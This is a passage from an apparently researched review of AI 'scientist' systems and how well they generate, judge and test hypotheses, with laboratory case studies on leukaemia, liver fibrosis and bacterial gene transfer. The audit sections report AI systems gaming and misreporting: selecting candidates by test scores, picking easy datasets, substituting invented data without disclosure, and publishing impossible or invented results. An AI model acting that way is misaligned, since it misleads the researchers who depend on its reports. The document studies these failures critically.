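| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain and then name it | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5, no special training | 61.1% | 46.0% |

Training on outcomes made a small model better than GPT-5 on language tasks, but in other fields the trained versions only about matched it. The test in those fields was also harder because it included pairs with almost equal results. Still, much of what the small model learned was probably specific to its field, so a judge trained on machine-learning results is unlikely to help much in assessing hypotheses about a cause of ALS.

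Good predictions did not always come with good explanations. As training went on, the version in the third row gave shorter and shallower explanations. It often justified its choice by saying the idea was more recent, even when neither description contained a date. A critic could therefore pick the right hypothesis and still give a scientist a useless explanation, so developers should test verdicts and explanations separately.

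The latest models are better forecasters without special training. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would raise or lower the score, and the weakest of the five models did so 69% of the time. However, half of the changes were meant to lower the score, and these may be easier to recognise than failed attempts to raise it. All five models also underestimated the effects of the largest changes.

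Even an R² of 0.49 can be useful for choosing among many ideas. If predictions and results follow bell curves, the idea that a model ranks first beats the average idea by, on average, √R² times as much as the best idea does. For Claude Opus 5.5 this is √0.49, or 70%. The figure depends heavily on the task, because the model's R² ranged from 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

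In nearly all of these forecasts, models choose between competing candidates. To choose between rival explanations, a judge has to predict the result of an experiment that distinguishes them, and *SciPredict* suggests that models are still poor at this in the natural sciences. Training on past results might help there, as it did in machine learning. But Wen and colleagues needed thousands of pairs with known winners, which are hard to collect in fields where an experiment takes months and many failures are never published.

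## What inspection of real runs shows

In most experiments on model judges, researchers supply the answers or hypotheses to compare. In a real run, the system also has to produce the alternatives, test them and respond to the results. Even an excellent judge is of little use if the system has only produced 50 wordings of the same idea.

### How different are the candidates?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much language models repeat themselves and each other. They gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists by *cosine similarity*, which is close to 1 for nearly identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

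In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little diversity.

Two answers to the same request can have a similarity of 0.8 even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Nobody has yet collected human answers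 to the same requests, so we can't say whether people's answers would be more varied.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 604 used a river. The team summarised such counts with the *effective number* of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

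Here p is each idea's share of the total. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4, and the number is lower when one idea dominates. Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86.

This would be a better measure for hypotheses than cosine similarity, which would score the two rival accounts of the bacterial islands' tails as near-duplicates and Robin's 30 drugs as a diverse set. Counting mechanisms avoids both errors. If eight of ten hypotheses about ALS had the nuclear pore as the cause, and the other two each had a different cause, the effective number of mechanisms would be 1.9.

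Neither study involved agents that read each other's proposals, so neither shows whether more agents, assigned roles or extra rounds would make the hypotheses more varied. Extra copies of one model will probably add little, because only about 5% of the ideas Claude generated for Si and colleagues were distinct. Roles look more promising, because a role is a kind of prompt, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

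Asking for several ideas at once may also help. In the metaphor test, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered more than one metaphor. Co-Scientist's simulated debate starts with three distinct hypotheses but then reduces them to one. More rounds of such debate could easily narrow the pool of hypotheses.

### An independent trial of Sakana's first system

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first AI Scientist on a subject they knew well, reducing the energy that recommender systems use (programs that predict, for example, which films a person will like). They supplied a working program, one dataset and two starting ideas, and GPT-4o proposed ten more.

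The ten ideas included removing parts of the model, storing its numbers less precisely, stopping training early and processing the data in small batches. All of these could save energy, and an engineer could combine several of them. They are competing candidates but not rival explanations.

The novelty check accepted all 12 ideas, including the two starting ideas, which the researchers knew were not new. One of these was *e-fold cross-validation*, a way to save energy by testing a program on fewer splits of the data. Semantic Scholar, the database that the system searches, contained papers using exactly that name. Beel and colleagues blame simple keyword matching. The check had rejected some ideas in their earlier trials.

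Five of the 12 experiments failed because of programming errors, and some of those that ran were no better. The e-fold experiment was supposed to try between two and five splits, but the program always used two and never reran the standard method for comparison. The system's paper still made e-fold look more accurate than the standard method, which is impossible by design because e-fold can only save energy.

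The seven finished papers cited a median of five sources, mostly old ones. Four contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Another presented a method as energy-efficient because it cut training time from 116 seconds to 115, although it used more memory.

The system's own reviewer correctly recommended rejecting all seven papers. Its most common complaint, that the research used only one small dataset, was fair, though the researchers had provided only one. It did not notice the flawed results or the missing sections. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers. Human reviewers had accepted five of those ten and rejected the one it accepted. A reviewer that rejects nine papers in ten regardless of quality would reject seven in a row almost half the time, so the seven correct rejections are weak evidence of good judgement. Rejecting all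 seven also gave the system no way to tell its better papers from its worse ones.

Beel and colleagues point out that they tested only one dataset and one research field. They were impressed by the price of about six dollars per paper, and they expect later systems to overcome many of these problems.

The second version of Sakana's AI Scientist still has some of these problems. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit of several systems, which could confirm the scores reported in only 5 of that version's 12 papers but flagged none of its 159 references. For another system, DeepScientist, the audit confirmed the scores in 11 of 12 papers but flagged 42 of 201 references. The paper promotes a competing system, so an independent repeat of the audit would be valuable.

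### Choosing easy tests and lucky results

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a program on the first, use the second (the *validation* set) to choose between versions, and keep the third (the *test* set) for a single final measurement. If they use the test set to choose between versions, the winner's score will be too high, because that version won partly by luck.

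Suppose 20 methods are all correct 70% of the time, and a researcher tests each on 1,000 examples. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 72.7% on average. A paper that reports only that method will claim an improvement of nearly three points where there is none.

*The more you automate, the less you see* describes a direct test for this kind of selection in Sakana's second AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source system. The researchers invented a task that the models could not have seen in training, in which a program had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. From each of 20 projects per system, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score and the worst candidate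 had the best. Each system chose 200 times from the original sets and 200 times from the altered ones.

| System | Candidate chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist, second version | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
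| AI Scientist, second version | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The choices should not have changed, because the test scores should have played no part in them. Yet Sakana's system chose the worst candidate about half the time when that candidate had the highest test score. A careful researcher would have been suspicious of a program that did badly in training and validation but very well on the test. Such extreme conflicts are rare in real projects, so the usual damage is probably closer to the three points in the example. But the experiment shows that a system working with real data can still favour the wrong candidate if it uses data that should play no part in the choice.

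The same audit examined which datasets the systems chose for their experiments when each could pick four from a list of 20 with meaningless names. When Sakana's system could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not. The favoured method is unlikely to fail on an easy dataset, so choosing one has much the same effect as using a strawman. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, whatever the order, in 82% of the runs in which it chose datasets.

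The researchers found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported only favorable measures. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented set, and did not always say so in their papers. In three of 20 runs, Sakana's system reported 100% accuracy on a task where the researchers had flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a valid result could not have been much above 80% or 70%.

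A critic that reads only the finished paper will rarely notice such problems. The team gave a Gemini model papers with and without four kinds of flaw, some of which they had planted. It classified 51% correctly from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% when it also had the code and the logs of the run. This suggests that Sakana's automated reviewer, which sees only the paper, could be improved inexpensively by giving it the code and logs too.

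The audit covers two systems from 2025. The researchers had to replace the model that wrote Sakana's code because its developer had withdrawn it. Newer models may choose more carefully, but withholding test scores from them would be a more reliable fix.

### Do agents revise their hypotheses?

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how agents reason. It includes more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight scientific fields and an analysis of a sample of 626 *traces*, the full records of what an agent wrote, did and observed. The agents were general-purpose and had no critics or tournaments, unlike systems such as Co-Scientist.

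Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others needed rival explanations. In one, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids. Silver and mercury ions react alike in many tests, so a good chemist would look for a reagent that reacts differently with each.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. It then marked the links between them, such as evidence contradicting a hypothesis. Two hypotheses counted as competing only if both were plausible at the same time and the agent compared them directly. A later revision of a hypothesis did not count as a competitor to it. The team then searched the diagrams for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

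| Pattern in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares competing hypotheses as evidence arrives | 17% | 7% | 4% |
| Changes a hypothesis because of contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 13% | 2% | 6% |
| States a hypothesis and never tests it | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Collects evidence and never uses it | 81% | 77% | 35% |
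| Never revises a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

The first row is the closest available measure of whether agents consider real alternatives, and even the best model did so in only about one trace in six. The average includes procedural tasks that may not need rivals, so the rate could be higher where rivals matter. The definition of competing hypotheses does not require them to fit the evidence equally well, or the agent to find a test that separates them, so strong rivals must be rarer than competing hypotheses in these traces. The coding also does not distinguish tests that could refute a hypothesis from tests that could only support it, so we don't know how often the agents looked for refuting tests.

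Ríos-García and colleagues emphasise that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, but a trace counts towards this figure even if the agent left only one result unused. Claude ran more tools than the other models and so had more results to leave unused, which may explain why the strongest model looks worst on this measure. If the annotating model overlooked how an agent used a result, it would also mark that evidence as ignored.

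Three experts checked the labels in 25 traces and agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, mainly because they judged nearly every label correct. This suggests the existing labels are mostly accurate, but this kind of check is less likely to reveal missing ones.

Revision rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often revision was necessary, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to change it. Claude changed a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, so it may have responded to most of the contradictions it recognised, though one trace can contain both patterns. The share of contradictions that led to a revision would be more informative than the share of traces with a revision.

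*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) avoids most of these problems by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. The researchers gave agents three versions of biological data: one intact, one with the evidence for the correct answer removed, and one with that evidence reversed. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the gene order, altered the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did, so the answers were stable enough for a fair comparison.

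When the evidence was missing, agents often noticed but gave the original answer anyway, and the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Agents often kept their answers even when the evidence was reversed. They were probably relying on what they had learned in training, or on what usually happens in biology. The main results for Claude cover only 22 tasks, with three runs of each, but they are worrying for any system that sends laboratory results back to a model, because an agent can describe a result correctly in its report and still ignore it when drawing a conclusion.

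Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that a better-designed system could correct this. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the *scaffold*, the program that gives the model its prompts and tools, for only 1.5%. They also let agents continue from the first steps of an earlier successful run. On the tasks that required hypotheses, this helped only when the agents received almost the entire solution.

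But the comparison covered only two scaffolds, both simple loops in which one model thinks and uses tools, so it can't show how much a separate critic, or a rule that requires a rival hypothesis, would contribute. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) provides some evidence that structure matters. An ordinary planning agent moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence, but never stated a belief and updated it. Under a protocol that required the agent to record its beliefs, every change in belief was linked to specific evidence. Such a record makes it easier to notice when an agent keeps a belief despite contrary evidence, although an agent can also fill in the record without reasoning any better.

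### One Co-Scientist debate, read closely

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* includes a debate about ALS, a rare example of how a hypothesis loses a match. Idea 1, about TDP-43 trapped at the nuclear pore, beat Idea 2, about the stress response.

Both ideas could be true, and the panel proposed no test to tell them apart. The first expert raised a more direct rival to Idea 1 by asking at the start whether TDP-43 might be held at the pore merely because it is already in the wrong place. This would explain the same trapping, but the misplacement would come before the trapping instead of after it. Researchers could test this by following neurons over time. The expert raised it only as a question, however, and the published excerpt contains no answer. Idea 1 won its match against a different opponent.

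The experts questioned both ideas, so Idea 1 could have lost, but the panel does not seem to have judged them by the same standard. One expert asked whether any evidence showed that such chemical changes affect how the pore proteins interact with TDP-43. Co-Scientist's own review of Idea 1 had already stated that there was no direct evidence for this. In the excerpt, the panel never returns to the point, but it counts a lack of evidence against Idea 2. Idea 2 also contradicted the conventional view, so it apparently had to meet a higher standard of proof.

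The reviews may have given the judge some outside information, but the experts in the excerpt cite no articles, not even for the reports of harm from long-lasting stress responses, which would support Idea 2.

Idea 2 was therefore a competing candidate, but the debate does not show whether it was a strong rival or a strawman. The transcript presents it only through the experts' comments, which are not enough to judge how well it fitted the known evidence. This is also a single, shortened match that the developers selected for publication. It shows that a match can be decided without addressing the scientific question, but not how often that happens.

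### How to measure the strength of rivals

None of these studies measures whether the hypotheses that lost tournament matches were strong rivals. To find out, researchers could draw 200 matches at random from finished runs, remove the verdicts and show each pair of hypotheses to specialists in the field. The specialists would record whether the two explain the same facts, whether both could be true, how well each fits the published evidence, and what observation would distinguish them.

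With 200 matches, the share of strong rivals would have a margin of error of at most seven percentage points. The researchers could also check each top-ranked hypothesis's matches to see whether it had ever beaten a strong rival.

The study should also record why each hypothesis lost. Readers could classify the main reason in the transcript as evidence, feasibility, novelty or presentation. Repeating each match with the hypotheses in the opposite order, and again with a judge from another company, would show how many verdicts depended on the order or the judge.

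Planting hypotheses in a tournament would be a stricter test. Researchers could choose a scientific dispute that experiments settled after the model's training ended, then enter the correct explanation, its most serious rival and an obvious strawman. Search results would be limited to literature from before the dispute was settled. Any competent judge should rank the strawman last, so the more informative result would be how often the correct explanation beat its serious rival, especially in disputes where most specialists had expected the rival to win.

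## Laboratory tests of the selected hypotheses

Laboratory results are free of most of the biases that affect model judges and human reviewers, because a drug's effect on cancer cells doesn't depend on how well a model argued for it. Researchers have published laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's hypotheses on leukaemia, liver fibrosis and gene transfer between bacteria, and of Robin's hypotheses on macular degeneration.

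### Leukaemia

Co-Scientist ranked existing drugs that might also work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts reviewed the 30 highest-ranked drugs and picked five for laboratory tests. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. The team also tested three candidates chosen for their novelty, and one of them, the compound KIRA6, worked.

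These are very small samples. With three hits in five, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and with one hit in three, anywhere from 1% to 91%. Eight drugs are too few to tell whether the more original suggestions fail more often, as one would expect.

KIRA6 inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar and a control line at 180 nanomolar. The practical value of this 18-fold difference depends on how many leukaemia cells a treatment has to stop. The table is based on the assumptions that each concentration produces half the drug's full effect in its cell line and that the effect follows the simplest standard dose curve.

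| Concentration of KIRA6 | Effect on leukaemia line | Effect on control line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nanomolar | 50% | 5% |
| 90 nanomolar | 90% | 33% |
| 990 nanomolar | 99% | 85% |

KIRA6 mostly spares the control cells at a low dose, but a dose high enough to stop nearly all the leukaemia cells would also stop most of the control cells. That is still a promising result for a first experiment, and chemists can often improve a compound's selectivity.

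The experiment also doesn't show why the leukaemia cells died. Chemists designed KIRA6 to block IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. Many compounds of this type also block other enzymes, so a rival explanation is that blocking one of those killed the cells. Researchers could test this by removing IRE1α from leukaemia cells and adding the drug. If these cells are as sensitive to KIRA6 as unmodified ones, the drug doesn't kill them by blocking IRE1α.

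*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats this kind of test as the main problem in designing experiments. It calls for a protocol whose possible outcomes distinguish a hypothesis from its alternatives, so a system must first work out an observable difference between them. Counting surviving cells is enough to choose between drugs, but not between two explanations of how one drug works.

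The leukaemia work also included seven drug combinations, which need a stricter comparison than single drugs do. Suppose one drug alone stops 40% of the cells and another stops 50%. If they act independently, the second will stop half of the 60% that survive the first, and together they will stop 70%. A combination can therefore outperform both of its drugs without any interaction between them. To favour the hypothesis that the two drugs reinforce each other over the rival hypothesis that they act independently, the combination would have to stop clearly more than 70%.

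### Liver fibrosis

Fibrosis is scarring that can eventually destroy the liver. For this test, Co-Scientist suggested three targets among the epigenomic modifiers, proteins that change gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. Drugs against two of the three targets worked.

*AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), by Guan and colleagues, describes the experiments. The team grew *organoids*, tiny pieces of human liver tissue containing several types of cell, and used them to test 25 drugs for toxicity and for their effect on fibrosis. Two drugs that Co-Scientist had recommended showed significant activity, as did three drugs already known to act against fibrosis. The results for the three known drugs show that the organoids can detect a working drug.

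This study also compared the system's choices with a person's. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the geneticist Gary Peltz of Stanford University asked Co-Scientist for three drug candidates and chose two more himself because they featured prominently in research on liver fibrosis. Neither of the drugs he chose helped.

Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs were hits and neither of Peltz's two was, but this difference could be due to chance. If two of the five drugs were bound to work and Peltz had randomly assigned three to the system and two to himself, both hits would have gone to the system 30% of the time. His way of choosing may also have handicapped him, since a drug can be prominent in the literature for years because nobody has managed to turn it into a treatment. The test compared Co-Scientist only with Peltz, so it cannot show whether the system's three candidates were any better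 than the ones it had ranked below them.

One of the two successful drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already use to treat a cancer. The researchers used TGFβ, a signalling protein that drives fibrosis, to provoke changes in the structure of chromatin, the material in which cells package their DNA. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that vorinostat reduced these changes by 91%, which is not a measure of scarring. Vorinostat blocks enzymes that modify chromatin, so one would expect it to affect chromatin even if it did nothing for a scarred liver. The 91% is therefore much weaker support for the hypothesis than the separate finding of anti-fibrotic activity.

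ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a blog post, reports critics' complaint that the suggestion wasn't new because researchers had already studied the drugs for liver fibrosis, but gives no details. Even if the complaint is right, the drugs worked, and finding neglected evidence in a huge literature is useful. But the result would then be better evidence of Co-Scientist's ability to search the literature than of its ability to choose between untested ideas.

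### Gene transfer between bacteria

In the gene-transfer test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain islands of bacterial DNA spread between species. The researchers had already worked this out but had not published the result. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that they were withholding it because of a pending patent and gave the system only their research question, introduction and reference list.

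Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the islands take tails from diverse phages and so reach more kinds of bacteria. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, which José Penadés co-wrote, reports that this matched the mechanism his team had confirmed experimentally. He and his co-authors also assessed the other four hypotheses in the top five, and some of these opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

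The dispute is about how much of the answer Co-Scientist had received. ArnoldIT repeats the criticism that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same team that contained a version of the hypothesis. This is largely correct, since the material the system used included that paper, which described how these islands take tails from phages. But the researchers still assumed then that the tail had to come from a phage infecting the same cell. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* presents the use of tails from unrelated phages, including some from different phage species, as the new finding.

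Penadés has accepted much of the criticism. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said, and the system had put the bits together. This is a fair defence, since combining published facts is a large part of forming a hypothesis. But the achievement is smaller than early headlines about a decade-old mystery suggested. The idea of stolen tails already existed, and Co-Scientist had only to extend it from phages in the same cell to a wider range of phages.

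Their assumption about the same cell had kept the specialists from taking that step. Co-Scientist may have overlooked this supposed limit, which would partly explain why its hypothesis was right. Such an omission can help when experts hold what Chamberlin called a ruling theory, but a system that overlooks constraints will also propose many things that really are impossible.

The two rival explanations differ over whether the island gets its tail inside or outside the cell. In the abstract's wording, Co-Scientist's hypothesis was that islands "hijack diverse phage tails". That could be true under either explanation, because many different phages can infect the same cell over time. On that wording, Co-Scientist correctly named the cause of the islands' wide spread but did not clearly choose between the rivals.

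*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a July assessment of the field, criticizes such systems because at least one celebrated result re-derived a mechanism that people had already established. That weakens the claim to discovery, but it makes the result a better test of Co-Scientist's ranking, which could be checked against a correct answer. Co-Scientist ranked the correct hypothesis first, but a random ordering of its top five would also have done so one time in five, so a single success is modest evidence. Twenty such questions, announced in advance and reported whatever the outcome, would be far more convincing. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing in London, told Horizons that the study was more of a "showcase paper".

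### Macular degeneration

Robin's researchers first tested the five top-ranked drugs, and one of them, Y-27632, made retinal cells better at engulfing debris. Robin had recommended a follow-up experiment on gene activity, in which Ghareeb and colleagues found that ABCA1, the gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, was more active in the treated cells.

This finding suggests a mechanism, since debris from the retina is rich in fats and a cell that engulfs more of it has more fat to remove. But the extra pumping could be either the cause or a consequence of the increased engulfing. Measuring gene activity produced a good new hypothesis, and the next step would be to test it against its rival by blocking ABCA1 before adding the drug. If the cells still engulfed more debris, the pump could not be the cause.

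Ripasudil, which Robin proposed in a later round, also worked. It blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, rho kinase, so the two should not count as independent hits for the ranking. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) names a second candidate that did well in the laboratory, KL001. This compound acts on proteins of the cell's internal clock, so its success is more independent evidence that Robin can find drugs that change engulfing.

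The ripasudil idea was new only if described narrowly. Ghareeb and colleagues write that nobody had previously proposed the drug for dry macular degeneration, and call it a "novel treatment". But the paper on donor cells that Robin's search had found already contained the general idea that blocking rho kinase improves engulfing. Robin connected that idea to this disease and picked a drug that doctors already prescribe, which could save years of safety testing. The word "treatment" is more doubtful than "novel", because the evidence came from cells in a dish.

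The screens could not test the assumption behind all these drugs, which is that better engulfing slows the loss of sight. Until a study shows this in an animal or a patient, no one can say that Robin chose the right mechanism from its list of ten.

### The missing control

None of these drug results shows that a tournament or pairwise ranking picked better hypotheses than a simpler method would have. To show that, researchers would have to test low-ranked or randomly selected candidates in the same experiment.

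Suppose that, in the leukaemia study, 40% of the drugs Co-Scientist considered would inhibit leukaemia cells at the doses used, whatever their rank, and that an experienced oncologist could choose well enough to raise this to 60%. The oncologist would then find three working drugs in five on average, whether choosing from the top 30, the bottom 30 or a shuffled list. The published result would look the same even though the ranking had contributed nothing.

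The proportion of drugs that would have worked is unknown and could be high. Many compounds harm cancer cells in a dish at a large enough dose, and the system was choosing among drugs for which it had already found some argument.

Experts also influence the outcome before the ranking starts. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* notes that people selected the problem and carried out the physical experiments in all the celebrated cases. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a feature from *Nature*, reports that two researchers at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts used Co-Scientist to look for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. They first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken certain protein clusters for the drug when they were the target. The system then produced 108 strategies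 overnight and discarded 107 of them.

The remaining strategy, which surprised the researchers, was to glue together the clusters that switch on the MYC gene until the cell could no longer read the DNA. A company co-founded by the head of their laboratory is trying to dissolve those clusters instead. When one of the researchers repeated the request with the time and budget of a doctoral project, Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. The verdict on an idea can therefore depend on a laboratory's time and budget. A laboratory that works only on the surviving idea won't learn how many of the other 107 would have succeeded.

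A fair test of the ranking would be relatively simple. Researchers would take a run that has ranked several hundred drugs and select the top 50 and another 50 at random from the rest, with no expert filtering. They would decide in advance what counts as a hit, then give the laboratory all 100 drugs under code numbers to test at the same doses. If 40% of the top-ranked drugs and 15% of the random ones work, they should see about 20 hits in the first group and seven or eight in the second. An experiment of this size would detect such a difference about four times in five.

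Smaller versions quickly become useless. With five drugs in each group and four hits in all, a lead of three hits to one, or a larger lead in the same direction, would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

The same experiment could measure what the experts add. Before seeing any results, an oncologist would mark ten favourites in each group. If the favourites did much better than the rest in both groups, while the top-ranked group did no better than the random one, the published hits would be due mainly to the experts' choices. Ten favourites per group would be too few to establish a moderate difference, but even a rough estimate would be new information.

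For Robin, the obvious experiment is to test all 30 drugs on its list. If ten of them worked, an AUC above about 0.72 would be hard to explain by chance. A ranking with a true AUC of 0.63, the same as that of Gemini's review scores on GPQA, would reach that level only about one time in five. Testing 30 drugs is therefore enough to confirm an excellent ranking but would probably miss a slightly useful one.

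This control is practical for drugs tested in cell cultures. When each hypothesis takes a year of work, few laboratories would spend that year on one that a system ranked last. Tests with hidden answers, like the one on gene transfer, are the better option in those cases.

### Systems that respond to experiments

A ranking matters less if a system can test many ideas and learn from the failures. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, an independent commentary from May 2026, classifies systems by whether outside checks are built into them. It counts Robin among the systems with a built-in laboratory test, because Robin accepts a candidate only after the test confirms the effect. It describes Co-Scientist as mainly generating hypotheses under a scientist's guidance, with experimental validation still needed afterwards.

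The distinction is useful, although a built-in experiment checks only what it measures, which in Robin's case is engulfing.

Google has since moved Co-Scientist closer to the first group. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, from August 2026, reports experiments in materials science, biology and computer science. In one, the system worked with a partly automated reactor to find a safer way of making MXenes, extremely thin materials usually made with hazardous chemicals. The product had the expected layered appearance, but the team has not yet confirmed its atomic structure. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, says this took 25 rounds of human feedback, which makes it hard to separate the system's contribution from the scientists'.

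In a second, cleaner materials test, Co-Scientist adapted recipes for three single-layer semiconductors to a particular laboratory's equipment, and all three grew at the first attempt. This is impressive if such recipes usually need several tries on new equipment. Judging how impressive would require a comparison with an experienced technician's first attempts using the published recipes.

The biology result is more direct evidence of whether the system can judge hypotheses. Co-Scientist used a small number of images to predict the patterns that engineered *E. coli* would form as they swarmed at different concentrations of a chemical that switches on the added genes. The predictions agreed quantitatively with unpublished measurements. This test is more demanding than the one on gene transfer, because a numerical prediction can fail in many more ways than a general statement about diverse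 tails. It would also be a test between rival hypotheses if the team showed what a competing model of the bacteria predicted and where the two predictions differed.

In computer science, where TechFeed says the system worked on its own, Co-Scientist designed a way of using extra computation to answer health questions. The design beat six leading models on two versions of HealthBench, a benchmark for medical conversations, and doctors who didn't know the source of the answers found less potential for harm. The abstract reports only the winning design, but scoring every candidate, including those the system would have ranked low, would have taken little effort. Publishing those scores next to the original rankings would supply the missing control.

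The August paper therefore gives better evidence than the original studies that Co-Scientist's proposals can work in practice and that the system can use results to improve them. But none of the paper's headline results compares high-ranked hypotheses with low-ranked ones.

Experiments can reveal problems that reviewers miss, as they did in a chemistry project by Google and the company Molecule.one. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's model, Maria, planned 384 automated experiments for a new reaction, and chemists adjusted the plan before it ran. The reaction did not take place as expected. After further checks, the chemists found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the models had noticed beforehand.

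The models had varied the starting compounds hundreds of times but left the faulty pair of ingredients almost unchanged. One experiment that happened to omit the problematic ingredient worked. The chemists and models replaced the ingredient, adjusted some other conditions and ran 96 more experiments, of which 37 succeeded. In the final round, six of seven experiments succeeded.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that after a failed experiment, a system should work out whether the problem was the hypothesis, the procedure, a reagent, an instrument or the analysis. In this project, the idea for the reaction was sound and a reagent was at fault. A system that had marked the direction as unsuccessful after 384 attempts would have rejected a correct hypothesis. A single experiment that did not share the others' mistake pointed to the real cause.
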